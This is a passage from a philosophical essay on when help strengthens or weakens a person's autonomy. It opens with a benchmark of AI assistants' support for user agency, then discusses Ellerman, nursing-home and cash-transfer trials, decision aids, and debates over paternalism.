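The tests of deferring resemble Ana's "whichever one you think". Each user asks the assistant to make a major decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for handing it over, such as stress. Assistants typically hesitated but then made a recommendation. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on these tests and xAI's 17.8%. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. Newer models were not always better either. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on maintaining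 social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked the grading by having 468 people assess 900 of the answers. The grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An individual's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. So the model approximated the group's opinion fairly well, but people disagreed a lot about what supports someone's agency.

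The users in these tests are imaginary and send only one message, so the scores do not show whether anyone became better at running their life. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target, and suggest randomised trials to find out how the behaviours affect people.

Rules about conduct can also be wrong for a particular person. An experienced user may know that her question is vague and prefer a quick guess to a request for details. Someone who willingly relies on a companion may be acting autonomously in Ryan and Deci's sense, but an assistant that agreed to the relationship would lose points. Similarly, Ben should usually leave the choice to Ana, but if she has compared four flats, narrowed them to two and asked him which has the better boiler, he should tell her.

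## Which kinds of help strengthen self-direction, and which weaken it?

When Ben tells Ana which flat has the better boiler, he saves her an afternoon. If he answers every such question for a year, she may never learn to find out for herself, and if he refuses to answer any, she may give up and ring her brother. The meaning of autonomy alone can't tell us which will happen, because that depends on how people respond to help. *Direct help* tries to produce the desired result in the recipient, while *indirect help* changes conditions so that the recipient can produce it. Ellerman thinks that the more directly effective outside help is, the more it replaces what people would otherwise do for themselves.

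### Overriding and undercutting

Ellerman applied this view to development aid in a 2005 book, *Helping People Help Themselves*. His 2025 article starts from the paradox of education that Nelson and Ryle described. Nelson thought we must resolve it or give up teaching. Ryle thought it came from a "semi-hydraulic" picture of teaching, in which a teacher pumps facts such as "Waterloo, 1815" into pupils until they can repeat them. On that picture, a teacher who wanted pupils to have initiative would have to pump that in too. But Ryle held that pupils have learned virtually nothing until they can do things, of their own accord, that the teacher never showed them.

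Nelson and Ryle object to one idea of how teaching works, but they do not show that teaching is futile. Ellerman thinks the idea they object to misleads helpers of every kind. He describes two ways in which a helper's will can replace the recipient's.

In the first, the helper *overrides* the recipient's will with instructions and incentives. Ellerman compares the recipients to people finding their way through a maze. The helper sees the way out from a helicopter above, shouts directions, and rewards or punishes them to keep them moving. The recipients may get out sooner, but they are following the helper's plan for the helper's rewards. The economist Albert Hirschman called one version of this the "visiting-economist syndrome", in which an expert gives firm advice after only a brief acquaintance with a country. Ben would be overriding Ana's will if he held back her deposit until she had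 attended six budgeting classes.

In the second, the helper *undercuts* the recipient by continuing to supply what she lacks until she has little reason to supply it herself. Ellerman worries about aid whose only condition is that people need it, though he does not object to emergency relief. At first the need comes from outside, perhaps from a flood, but after some years the aid starts to reward people for staying in need, which economists call *moral hazard*. The urban theorist Jane Jacobs complained that World Bank loans for basic necessities in the 1970s had turned poor countries into "vast charity wards". Helpers may also benefit from this dependence. Ivan Illich, whom Ellerman follows here, thought that the helping professions keep discovering new needs that only they can meet, and so teach people to be helpless.

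The two failures can occur together. The railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built his workers a model town with everything he thought they needed, but he overlooked their need to run their own lives. They went on strike in 1894. The reformer Jane Addams compared him to King Lear, who was generous to his daughters on his own terms.

John Stuart Mill proposed a test for spotting this kind of help. Assistance should not replace a person's own "labour, skill, and prudence", but only give her a better hope of succeeding by them. Ben's help passes if he guarantees Ana's deposit, because she still has to find a flat and pay the rent, but it fails if he picks the flat for her. The test is harder to apply when help replaces one of the three but supports another. Suppose a charity pays half of Ana's rent so that she can train as a bookkeeper. The money replaces some of her labour, but it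 lets her acquire a skill, and taking it may be prudent.

To show why indirect help is better, Ellerman borrows an example from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A father has ten minutes to improve his child's vocabulary. If explaining a word takes a minute, he could teach her ten words. He could instead spend the time showing her how to use a dictionary. She would then know no new words, but there would no longer be any limit on how many she could learn. The worse method would produce a higher score on a vocabulary test given right after the ten minutes, so the timing of the measurement matters when researchers study the effects of help. The example also shows that indirect help need not end dependence. The child now depends on a dictionary, but this isn't a problem because she can open it whenever she likes.

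Ellerman supports his view mainly with quotations from philosophers and with examples, so it still needs testing. The view would be true by definition if we called help "direct" only when it takes over from the recipient, so we have to classify the help before we look at the result. Ellerman's view then makes predictions that could turn out to be false: people will become less capable if others do things for them, they will work less if relief goes on for years, and instructions and rewards will weaken their own motives.

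### Doing things for people

Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested the first prediction in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982). They divided 72 residents at random into three groups and gave them a simple jigsaw puzzle to do over several sessions. Staff helped one group put the pieces in place, only encouraged the second, and left the third alone. Afterwards, the residents who had been helped did worse at the puzzle than before, and those who had only been encouraged did better.

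This is close to what Ellerman would expect, and the test is fair because both groups had a friendly person beside them. But the explanation may simply be that someone whose helper places half the pieces gets less practice. If that is all that happened, Ben can safely read one lease for Ana when she is exhausted, so long as she reads the next. If the help also taught residents that they were incapable, even occasional help might do harm. The experiment also measured only competence at one small task over a short period, which is far less than running one's life requires.

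Care staff sometimes describe the same process on a larger scale. *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* reports interviews with staff in care homes in Hunan, China. Staff said that some residents who had received extensive help for a long time had grown used to it and lacked the confidence to start doing things again. But the same residents were often weak, in pain or afraid of falling. One woman had insisted on using her wheelchair until she broke her leg, and then became so used to staying in bed that she refused to use the wheelchair again. Her injury and the months of care came together, so we can't tell from the interviews how much each contributed.

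### The plant experiment

A more famous study tested the opposite idea, that giving people more to do would make them stronger. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that many nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had hardly any decisions to make. At a home in Connecticut, the administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They also got some choices to make and a plant to look after. Residents on another floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after their plants. In questionnaires and observations, the first group improved significantly more in alertness, active participation and general well-being.

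The effects on mood were modest. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, between a week before the talk and three weeks after it, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 among the residents given responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other floor. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the residents given responsibility were happier to begin with, and the figures cover only 45 people because 51% did not respond.

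The study became famous for its follow-up 18 months later. Nurses' ratings still favoured the residents who had received responsibility, and fewer of them had died (7 out of 47, compared with 13 out of 44). The researchers initially reported a test statistic of z = 3.14 for deaths, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The next year they published a correction that cut the figure to about 1.7, and they called the result "only marginally significant". Green (2014), a psychologist writing to a mailing list for psychology teachers, gives the corrected probability as p = 0.08 and adds that an ordinary chi-square test on the numbers of deaths is not significant either. Few readers noticed the correction. A McKnight's article, *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, reports 848 citations for the study and six for the correction.

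The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high among residents without responsibility as among those with it. But there were only 20 deaths, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 6.7. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, because a study this small could easily miss a real effect, but the evidence is also too weak to justify telling care homes that plants save lives.

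Hall's other criticism is more serious. The researchers assigned the two treatments to whole floors instead of individuals, to stop residents from comparing how they were treated. The experiment therefore had, in effect, a sample of two floors, and any other difference between them could explain the results. One floor might have had more sunshine, better staff or fitter residents.

Even if the difference was real, its cause is unclear. Residents on one floor got the talk, the choices and the plant together, so any one of these might have been enough. The administrator also told the other residents that they were in the staff's hands, so the difference may have arisen because that talk harmed them, even if the first talk did no good. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes a later version that used a bird feeder instead of the plant and added a third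 group as a control. This is a better design, but with only 40 residents in three groups, it could detect only large effects. Another small trial, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence and Self-Esteem*, found that residents given more opportunity for choice and responsibility scored higher on perceived competence and self-esteem than a group of 14 whose message stressed the home's commitment to serving them. That agrees with the original finding, although it concerns how competent people feel rather than what they can do.

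The plant experiment only partly supports Ellerman's view. The home helped indirectly, by changing residents' circumstances and leaving the rest to them, and this seems to have done some good. But someone in authority also told residents to take responsibility for themselves. If telling people to be independent works, then at least some instructions don't override their initiative.

### When the help stops

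Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment in the 1970s with 40 residents of a retirement home, using visits from college students. Some residents decided when the student came and for how long. Some had no say but knew in advance when the student would come, some got visits at unpredictable times, and some got none. The residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew when to expect them both did better than the other two groups. This suggests that residents benefited from having something to look forward to, and that control added little.

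Schulz and Barbara Hanusa went back to the residents over the next few years and reported in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978) that the people who had benefited most had declined steeply after the visits ended, while the others had stayed about the same. Each group had only ten people, so the exact pattern shouldn't be given much weight. But it is a warning to helpers, because anyone who evaluated the programme on the last day of the visits would have called it a success.

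The residents may have declined because they lost a pleasure and their control over it, rather than because of undercutting. Nobody had been doing things for them that they used to do for themselves. The Connecticut residents could keep their plants, which may be why their gains seemed to last. Ana could face a similar loss. If she does well only because Ben is always available on Thursdays, she will be worse off when he closes her file, even if she has not become helpless. He could reduce this risk by connecting her with people who will still be there, such as a tenants' group.

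### Whether lasting relief stops people working

Undercutting is easiest to test when the help is money. If Ellerman is right that long-term relief weakens people's incentive to help themselves, those who receive it should work less. In *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (2017), Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash-transfer programmes in six developing countries. They found no systematic evidence that the transfers reduced the share of people who worked or the number of hours they worked.

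Some of those programmes were fairly short, so recipients may not have expected the money to last. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee et al., 2023) reports a trial in Kenya that tests this better. In some of the trial's 295 villages, every adult receives about 75 US cents a day for twelve years, so people know that the help will continue. After about two of the twelve years, they were not working less overall, though many had moved from paid jobs into running their own businesses. These results are early, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that long-term charity corrupts, at least where people are very poor and have profitable things to do with the money.

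Results from the United States are less favourable to cash. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois 1,000 dollars a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people 50 dollars a month. In the 2024 version, the larger payment reduced the share of people in work by 2 percentage points and cut working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They did not move into noticeably better jobs, although some younger recipients may have been more likely to study.

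The money did reduce work, as Ellerman would expect, but by only about a quarter of an hour per working day. The trial also leaves out most of the mechanism he describes. Suppose someone gets 1,000 dollars a month and is offered extra work for 800. If the payment shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the work leaves her only 400 dollars better off, because part of her payment depends on her staying poor. In the US trial, participants kept the whole payment whatever they earned, so she would be 800 dollars better off. If she still turned the work down, it would be because she could afford to, not because she was protecting her payment. Ellerman objects to relief that depends on continuing need, and unconditional cash is one way to avoid that condition.

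It is also unclear whether working less makes people less autonomous. The trials measure hours worked, but not whether people chose those hours for their own reasons. A mother who gives up a Sunday shift to be with her daughter does less paid work because she has more control over her week. Another woman who gives up the same shift but regrets how she spends the time may have gained nothing. By Mill's test, the money has replaced some of both women's labour, though only the second woman has reason to complain.

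### Rewards, pressure and reasons

The prediction about overriding has better support. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments on rewards in 1999. When people expected a tangible reward, such as money, for doing something they already found interesting, they tended to do less of it in their free time once the reward had gone. Praise usually had the opposite effect. This fits Ellerman's picture of a helper whose rewards replace the recipient's own motives. But rewards did not have the same effect on dull tasks, where people had little interest to lose, so Ben would probably not weaken Ana's motivation by paying her to fill in a housing-benefit form.

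Many of the psychologists who studied rewards went on to ask what helpers should do instead, and their answer was *autonomy support*. A teacher or doctor who practises it considers the other person's point of view, explains the reasons for a request, avoids pressuring language and offers some choice. Helpers can learn to do this. Yu-Lan Su and Johnmarshall Reeve combined 19 studies of training programmes in 2011 and found an average improvement in autonomy-supportive behaviour of 0.63 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a training course.

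The effects on recipients are smaller. Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) combined 73 trials of health programmes based on self-determination theory, which also underlies the Relative Autonomy Index. The programmes led to small-to-medium improvements in how willingly people acted and in behaviour such as exercise. The changes in behaviour persisted at follow-up, and people whose willingness increased tended to change their behaviour more. In education, Julien Bureau and colleagues (2022) combined 144 studies of more than 79,000 students. Students who saw their teachers as supportive of autonomy had more self-determined motives for studying. This result is a correlation, so it may be that keen students prompt their teachers to be more supportive or simply think better of them.

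These findings support Ellerman's view of pressure, but they suggest that directness is not the problem. An autonomy-supportive doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking and explains why is being direct about the result she wants. It seems to matter more whether the patient can understand the reasons and feels able to disagree. Similarly, Ben could tell Ana outright that she shouldn't sign a lease with a blank page in it, without displacing her judgement. Keeping quiet so that she could discover this herself would be a poor way to respect that judgement.

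### Teaching people to start things themselves

Ryle asked how a teacher could impose initiative on a pupil. An experiment in Togo tried something close to this. In *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa*, Campos, Frese and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,500 owners of small businesses in Lomé to three groups of 500, which received a standard business course, a course in *personal initiative*, or no training. The standard course taught accounting, marketing, managing staff and registering a business. The personal initiative course taught people to start things without prompting, look for opportunities, set goals and get round obstacles.

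Each course involved 36 hours in a classroom over four weeks, then a three-hour visit from a trainer each month for four months. About 84% of those invited to each course took part. The researchers then followed the businesses for more than two years.

| Compared with no training | Standard course | Personal-initiative course |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profits | +11% (not statistically significant) | +30% |
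| Index of innovation, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| Index of access to finance | About half the effect of the other course | +0.15 standard deviations |
| Initiative shown in the business | Increased | Increased almost twice as much |

The difference in profits between the courses is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). The standard course may still have done some good, since its results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 25%. The personal-initiative course also seems to have worked as intended. Its participants introduced more new products, and these were more likely to be their own ideas than copies of what others were selling. They also ended up using nearly as many standard business practices as people who took the standard course, although their own course did not focus on those practices. The personal-initiative course cost $756 per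 person invited and paid for itself in about a year.

This supports part of Ellerman's view. The standard course resembles the father who explains words one at a time, and the initiative course resembles the one who hands over the dictionary. But Ellerman also says that the right kind of help could never be a twelve-point programme that someone could implement, because that would be social engineering again. Campos and colleagues implemented a programme with a fixed timetable for hundreds of people, and many of them became more enterprising, so people can evidently learn initiative on a course.

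The course was voluntary, however. The owners had all applied to a government project, they could stay away, and those who came paid about ten dollars. They already averaged 4.2 out of 5 on the researchers' scale of initiative. People who sign up for help in becoming more enterprising have made it their own aim, and the experiment does not show what would happen if a lender forced its clients to attend.

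Campos, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success*, returned after seven years and found that the course had raised average profits by 91 dollars a month, compared with 60 in the original study. After two years, the researchers had been unable to detect any difference between the sexes. Since then, the benefit had grown for men as they built up capital and became more confident in their abilities, but had stayed flat or declined for women, who had built up much less capital.

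One possible explanation is that the women learned as much as the men but could do less with what they learned, because of demands on their money and time or because others controlled what they owned. The published summary does not establish this, but relational theories of autonomy give us reason to look for it. If this explanation is right, more training would be the wrong remedy, and a helper might do more by changing who can take money out of the business.

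### Helping patients to decide

The largest body of evidence on helping people make a choice comes from medicine. A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that explains a patient's options, gives the evidence on their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which of these matter most. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combined 209 randomised trials that compared decision aids with usual care. The trials had 107,698 participants and covered 71 kinds of decision, such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for cancer.

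| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Uncertainty about one's own values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

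If 40 patients in 100 would otherwise make an informed choice that matched their values, a ratio of 1.75 means that about 70 would do so with an aid. If 25 would otherwise leave the decision to the doctor, about 18 would with an aid. The reviewers have high certainty in most of these results, but only moderate certainty in the one about matching values. Consultations in which patients used an aid lasted only about a minute and a half longer.

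These results count against a strong reading of the claim that effective help displaces self-help. A decision aid can inform people very effectively, and patients who use one tend to take a larger part in the decision. It also passes Mill's test easily, because it gives patients information they can use in exercising their own prudence. Ellerman could fairly reply that a decision aid is indirect help, since it leaves the choice to the patient. But then his view permits a good deal of plain instruction, because an aid tells people facts they didn't know and could not easily have discovered, as Ben does when he answers the question about the boiler.

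### Feeling willing and choosing in line with one's values

The health and education programmes made people feel more willing, and decision aids led more people to choose in line with their values. Both are improvements, but neither necessarily brings a person closer to fuller autonomy.

It can take surprisingly little to make people feel willing. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, combined 41 studies of children and adults. Having a choice increased people's interest in a task, their effort, their performance and how competent they felt. But the effect on interest was stronger when the choice was irrelevant to what they were there to learn. Letting a pupil pick the colour of her pen might increase her interest more than letting her pick which problem to work on.

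This should worry anyone who takes willingness as a sign of self-government. Suppose Ana's partner had read the literature on autonomy support. He might have explained why he chose the flat, sympathised with her disappointment, avoided giving orders, and let her pick the curtains. She would probably have felt much more willing to live there, but he would still have decided where they lived. On Frankfurt's theory, her willingness might be enough to make the life her own. On Oshana's, her willingness would make no difference. On Christman's, whether the life was her own would depend on how she would feel if she saw what he had been doing.

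The measure for decision aids is more demanding, because the patient has to be well informed. *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes*, the protocol for a screening trial, adds that people making an informed choice "are neither deceived nor coerced". A patient who meets these conditions has probably made one decision competently, and researchers have good reason to count that as a success, although they take her values as she states them.

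Suppose a woman with a badly worn hip uses a decision aid that asks what matters most to her. She ranks "not being a burden on my husband" well above being free of pain, so she declines the operation. She understands the risks, and her choice matches her values. She may simply love her husband and know that he is ill. Or he may have made fun of her complaints for thirty years, until she came to believe that her pain was not worth anyone's trouble. A trial of the aid would count her decision as a success in either case. If the question about values made her wonder for the first time why her own pain came last, the aid might do her more good, but the trial might record a failure because she left the clinic less certain of her values than when she arrived.

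George Agich's *Reassessing Autonomy in Long-term Care* (1990) raises another doubt about counting choices, similar to Wall's point about options that engage nobody. Agich points out that a nursing home might let residents choose their meals, their outings and whether to play bingo, and still offer nothing that any of them can identify with. He thinks most of a person's autonomy lies in habits and attachments she seldom thinks about, so a helper who looks only at moments of decision will miss it.

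Agich also rejects the assumption, which runs through Ellerman's work, that becoming more autonomous means becoming independent of outside help. On that view, any lasting dependence looks like a failure. Agich argues that people can depend heavily on others and still be autonomous, provided the help supports what they identify with. His example is a woman who uses a wheelchair and needs help with many everyday activities. She is devoted to a charity called Food for Peace, stuffs envelopes for its local branch twice a week, and is delighted when its work appears on television. She doesn't care whether she has her bath on Thursday morning or Friday afternoon. If the staff applied Avorn and Langer's result and made her wash and dress herself with nothing but encouragement, she might well get better at it. But if this left her too tired to stuff envelopes, she would be less able to live by what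 she cares about, even though she had become more independent.

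## May a helper limit someone's choices to make them more autonomous?

Making a nursing-home resident wash herself at least adds to what she can do, but helpers are sometimes tempted to take away a choice instead. Suppose that in Ana's second week in temporary accommodation, Ben's office receives a letter in which her former partner offers her a rent-free room in the old house if she accepts by Friday. Ben knows that Ana has hardly slept and that she feels guilty about leaving. He thinks she would accept this week but refuse next week. If he holds the letter back until Saturday, she will lose the chance to accept the offer, but she may be more likely to have a life of her own.

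Respecting someone's autonomy and promoting it usually require the same action. *Moving from ‘fully’ to ‘appropriately’ informed consent in genomics* bases most of the case for informed consent on promoting autonomy, but a doctor who explains an operation clearly, and doesn't perform it if the patient refuses, also respects her autonomy. The two aims conflict when a patient would decide better after something she doesn't want, such as waiting another week.

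### Why constraints might help

In *Forced to be free?*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that doctors can make patients more autonomous by limiting how freely they give consent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Informed consent matters because it protects patients' autonomy.
2. To be autonomous, a person must be able to shape her life by her own values. It is not enough that nobody else rules her.
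3. People reason with known biases, which get worse when they are tired or frightened, as patients often are.
4. These biases lead people to make choices that defeat their own most important goals.
5. So some constraints on the consent process can increase patients' autonomy.

Levy argues that a patient whose biases defeat her own aims has already lost some autonomy, even if no doctor has interfered with her choices. He is therefore not arguing for giving up some autonomy in return for better health.

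Biases can do this in two ways. Some cause *cognitive illusions*, which lead people to misapply values they really hold. For example, a patient with gangrene might refuse an amputation because she expects to always be miserable without her leg, and choose antibiotics that will very probably fail. Levy cites evidence that people who become disabled report more positive than negative emotions within eight weeks. If she is wrong about how she would feel, refusing may not protect the happiness she values.

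Other biases make people act on attitudes they don't endorse, even when they have the facts right. Levy's main example is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a future good rises very steeply as it gets close. A common formula divides the good's value by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose a patient has a blood test in ten days. Skipping the needle would be worth 5 to her on the day, and the result, which would arrive three days later, is worth 10. If *k* is 1 per day, then:

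| When she considers it | Skipping the needle | Getting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 5 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.45 | 10 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.71 |
| At the appointment | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |

Suppose a patient plans to have a blood test, then walks out when she sees the needle. She would never have changed her mind if each day's delay had reduced the value she put on having the test and the value she put on avoiding the needle by the same percentage. Levy thinks autonomy includes being able to carry out one's will over time, so someone who keeps reversing her plans in this way is less autonomous. He concedes that not everyone considers such discounting irrational.

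It is hard to dispute that people reason badly under stress, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looked. Richard Lucas (2007) used large German and British surveys to follow people who became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and recovered little over the following years. They may still have had more good moments than bad ones. But an adviser who assures a frightened patient that she will adapt may be replacing her mistaken belief with a different one.

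Levy supports giving patients more time and teaching them about their biases, which would be simpler than limiting their choices, but he doubts that either would be enough. Once people have chosen, they tend to see their choice as much better than the alternatives, so a patient who sticks to her decision for a week may only be justifying it to herself. Frightened people also lack the concentration needed to correct their own reasoning.

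He therefore proposes specialists in informed consent, trained to recognise common errors of reasoning. They could tell a patient which bias they suspect, say that they think she will regret her choice, and arrange for her to meet people who chose each way. Hospitals might require such meetings and impose a cooling-off period, with a longer wait for procedures that patients often regret. If a patient is likely to panic as an operation approaches, the hospital might make it harder for her to withdraw, perhaps by asking her to attend several counselling sessions first. But she must always be able to withdraw in the end. If she rejects treatment because of an unusual religious commitment, the doctors should accept her decision.

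Most of this is less drastic than "forced to be free" suggests. A specialist who argues with a patient removes none of her options, and she can ignore the advice. The compulsory waits and counselling, however, stop her from doing what she wants now.

### Who has the authority?

Levy thinks liberals oppose paternalism mainly because they believe people know best how to pursue their own good. If that were the only reason, evidence that people are biased would weaken the case against paternalism. Jan Narveson, in *Comment on Levy's ‘Forced to be free?’*, replies that the liberal objection is moral and does not depend on who knows more. An outsider who disagrees with someone about what is good for her has no authority to override her preference. This is close to Darwall's point about the parents and the broccoli. Narveson also doubts that an adviser can discover what a patient values independently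 of the preferences she expresses.

Levy answered his critics in *The best of all possible paternalisms?* (2014). He thinks people's values are fairly stable, so others can learn them from how a person behaves. He also takes up a point from another commentator, J. D. Trout, that leaving people to choose without constraint can show as much "contempt for autonomy" as overriding a passing wish, because it makes them more likely to make choices they will regret. Levy's policies would steer people but let anyone who insists go ahead.

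This fairly answers the charge that he would sacrifice autonomy, but it doesn't fully answer the question of authority. Even if a compulsory week's wait would make a patient's decision more her own, whoever imposes it still needs the authority to do so. The appeal to stable values also works best for people whose past choices were their own. If Ben tried to learn Ana's values from her behavior over the last ten years, he would mostly learn what her partner wanted.

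Giving a person what she wants does not always recognise her authority either. Derek Parfit held that we respect people's autonomy when we help them achieve their aims. But Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that we can disrespect someone's will even while doing what he wills because he wills it. For example, Ben might hand over the letter because he judges that Ana's anger at losing it would do her more harm than the room. He would be treating her wish as an important fact about her welfare, and if she were less easily angered, he would keep the letter.

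### Commitments already made

One way to avoid the conflict, proposed in Terlazzo's *Respect for Autonomy or Promotion of Autonomy*, is for the state to promote children's autonomy and respect that of adults. Promoting autonomy can mean getting people to do something they would not have chosen, such as practising critical thinking. Learning to think critically benefits children because they have not yet formed the commitments that will make them who they are. If they learn it early, they can choose those commitments well.

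Adults often have commitments that formed "behind our backs", without much reflection. Terlazzo accepts that an adult may be worse off than if she had chosen more carefully. But the adult cannot now become the person she would have been, and she knows better than anyone else which commitments matter to her. Terlazzo's later article *Autonomy and Settling* bases adults' exemption from paternalism on their well-being and the value of settling, rather than directly on their autonomy.

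This explains why a school may insist on lessons that nobody may impose on a forty-year-old. It applies less clearly to Ana. Some of her commitments formed while someone else controlled her life, and she is now deciding which to keep, so she is less settled than most adults. That is arguably a reason for Ben to treat her a little more like a pupil, but nobody knows better than she does which parts of her old life she still cares about, and he would be treating her as not ready to decide, as her partner did.

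### Helping and not interfering

The philosopher Michael Smith tries to derive duties to help and not to interfere from what it is to be an agent at all. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, sets out the argument:

1. Some concepts include a standard. Anyone who understands what a toaster is knows roughly what makes one good. "Agent" is also such a concept, and a good agent is very able to know the world and to get what she wants for its own sake.
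2. These two abilities can conflict. Someone might want to believe that she is healthy whatever the evidence. To be coherent, an ideal agent would also need a stronger desire not to interfere with her own reasoning.
3. She would want the same for her future self, and would want that self to have the ability to reason.
4. She depends on other people in much the same way, and they depend on her, so it would be arbitrary to care only about her own abilities.
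5. What a person has reason to do depends on what her ideal counterpart would want. So everyone has reason to help others have rational capacities, and not to interfere when they use them.

Smith conjectures that these reasons are moral obligations. The step from oneself to other people is the most controversial, since someone might depend on her neighbours without needing to care about strangers. Even if the argument succeeds, the two obligations can conflict. If someone plans to take a drug that will damage her mind, a friend can protect her future capacities only by interfering with her present choice.

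Davis argues that non-interference should usually come first. He imagines friends enrolling him in a summer econometrics course without his consent. The course might improve his understanding of the world, but he would resent it and learn little. He adds that a choice, even a mistaken one, becomes part of the person's outlook. Someone who takes up an unsuitable career may train for it, move house for it and build other plans around it, so stopping her would disrupt far more than one bad decision. A drug user's choice, by contrast, may conflict with nearly everything else he wants, so the case for deferring to him is weaker.

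This explains why central commitments often deserve more respect than passing impulses. But it has an awkward consequence for people who have lived under someone else's control. Ana built her job, friendships and habits around deferring to her partner, so by this standard her deferring deserved more respect with every year it lasted. Davis could answer that deferring never fitted her deeper wishes, but it might have come to fit them if she had stayed long enough.

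He also defends the stronger claim that non-interference is always required and help only sometimes. Anyone can avoid interfering with others by doing nothing, but nobody could help everyone who needs it. This is a good reason to limit the duty to help, since trying to help everyone would leave a person unable to live her own life. It does not show that non-interference matters more in a particular case. Ben could easily obey a rule never to telephone a client, but that would not make the rule more important than warning Ana about a gas leak.

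### Coercion for a person's own sake

Governments can limit choices on a much larger scale than Ben can. *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn 2012) argues that a liberal state can be committed to promoting its citizens' autonomy without coercing them for their own good. Colburn builds on Raz's idea that an autonomous person makes her own life, and adds that she must be *responsible* for how it goes. This means that her free choices must help explain how her life goes, and that it must be appropriate to hold her to account for it, for example with praise or blame.

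He argues that successful coercion always reduces at least one of these kinds of responsibility, and so reduces autonomy. A state committed to autonomy therefore has no reason to coerce someone for her own sake alone. It may still tax her to pay for other people's schooling.

This answers an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who suggested that a state could block only people's bad options without affecting their choice among good ones. Similarly, Ben might think that hiding one letter leaves Ana just as free to choose among decent flats. On Colburn's view, if coercion had kept Ana away from the old house, her new life would be less her own achievement, even if every flat on her list was excellent.

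But showing that coercion always reduces autonomy does not rule out coercing someone for the sake of greater autonomy later. Suppose a compulsory three-day wait makes Ana slightly less responsible for this week and much more responsible for the next ten years. Someone who only wanted to maximise her autonomy would impose the wait. Colburn assumes that a commitment to autonomy rules out reducing it for the person's own sake, and calls this uncontroversial. It is uncontroversial when nothing is gained in return, but if the reduction might give her more autonomy later, we need a further reason to reject it, such as her authority over her own life.

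Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, denies that autonomy deserves so much weight. She draws on the same kind of psychology as Levy but concludes that governments should sometimes remove options. She would ban cigarettes and trans-fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more, and limit how much they can borrow. Most people would stop a stranger from drinking antifreeze that he mistook for a sports drink, even if he insisted on finishing it. Conly thinks that many ordinary choices resemble his, and that education and incentives often fail to prevent them. Sunstein defends nudging in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, replying that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons.

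Conly thinks coercion should serve goals that people already have rather than impose other people's values, and only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including how much people resent it. She would not let experts arrange marriages or keep people out of careers, because nobody knows enough about who will suit whom or who has talent, and losing such a choice would hurt too much.

She openly acknowledges that a ban is coercive, which is a merit of her position. She need not say that a smoker has really chosen the ban, the kind of claim Berlin thought dangerous. But "people's own goals" are less definite than her position suggests. A man may want both a long life and a cigarette after dinner, and a ban then decides for him how much weight each goal gets, as well as how he should pursue them.

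Conly gives Ben little support, even though she defends coercion more strongly than the others. In her 2014 reply to critics, also called *Against Autonomy*, she says she has not supported paternalism by private individuals. They act without public input or expert scrutiny, so they are too likely to make mistakes, and their constant interference would drive people crazy. She places institutions such as hospitals between individuals and the state. Like a hospital, a housing office might adopt a published rule, such as a three-day wait before any client signs a long lease. Clients could challenge that rule because they would know about it, but Ana can't challenge the drawer because she doesn't know about it.

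### What the recipient is trying to do

People seldom pursue their own autonomy as such. Lillehammer (2012), in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person*, gives the example of buying toothpaste. A shopper reads the labels, perhaps asks the pharmacist, and tries to choose a good one. Thinking about the importance of governing himself would probably fluster him. A friend who believes he is wasting his money may think about his autonomy, because it is a reason not to stop him, but the shopper himself isn't aiming to be free to make a mistake.

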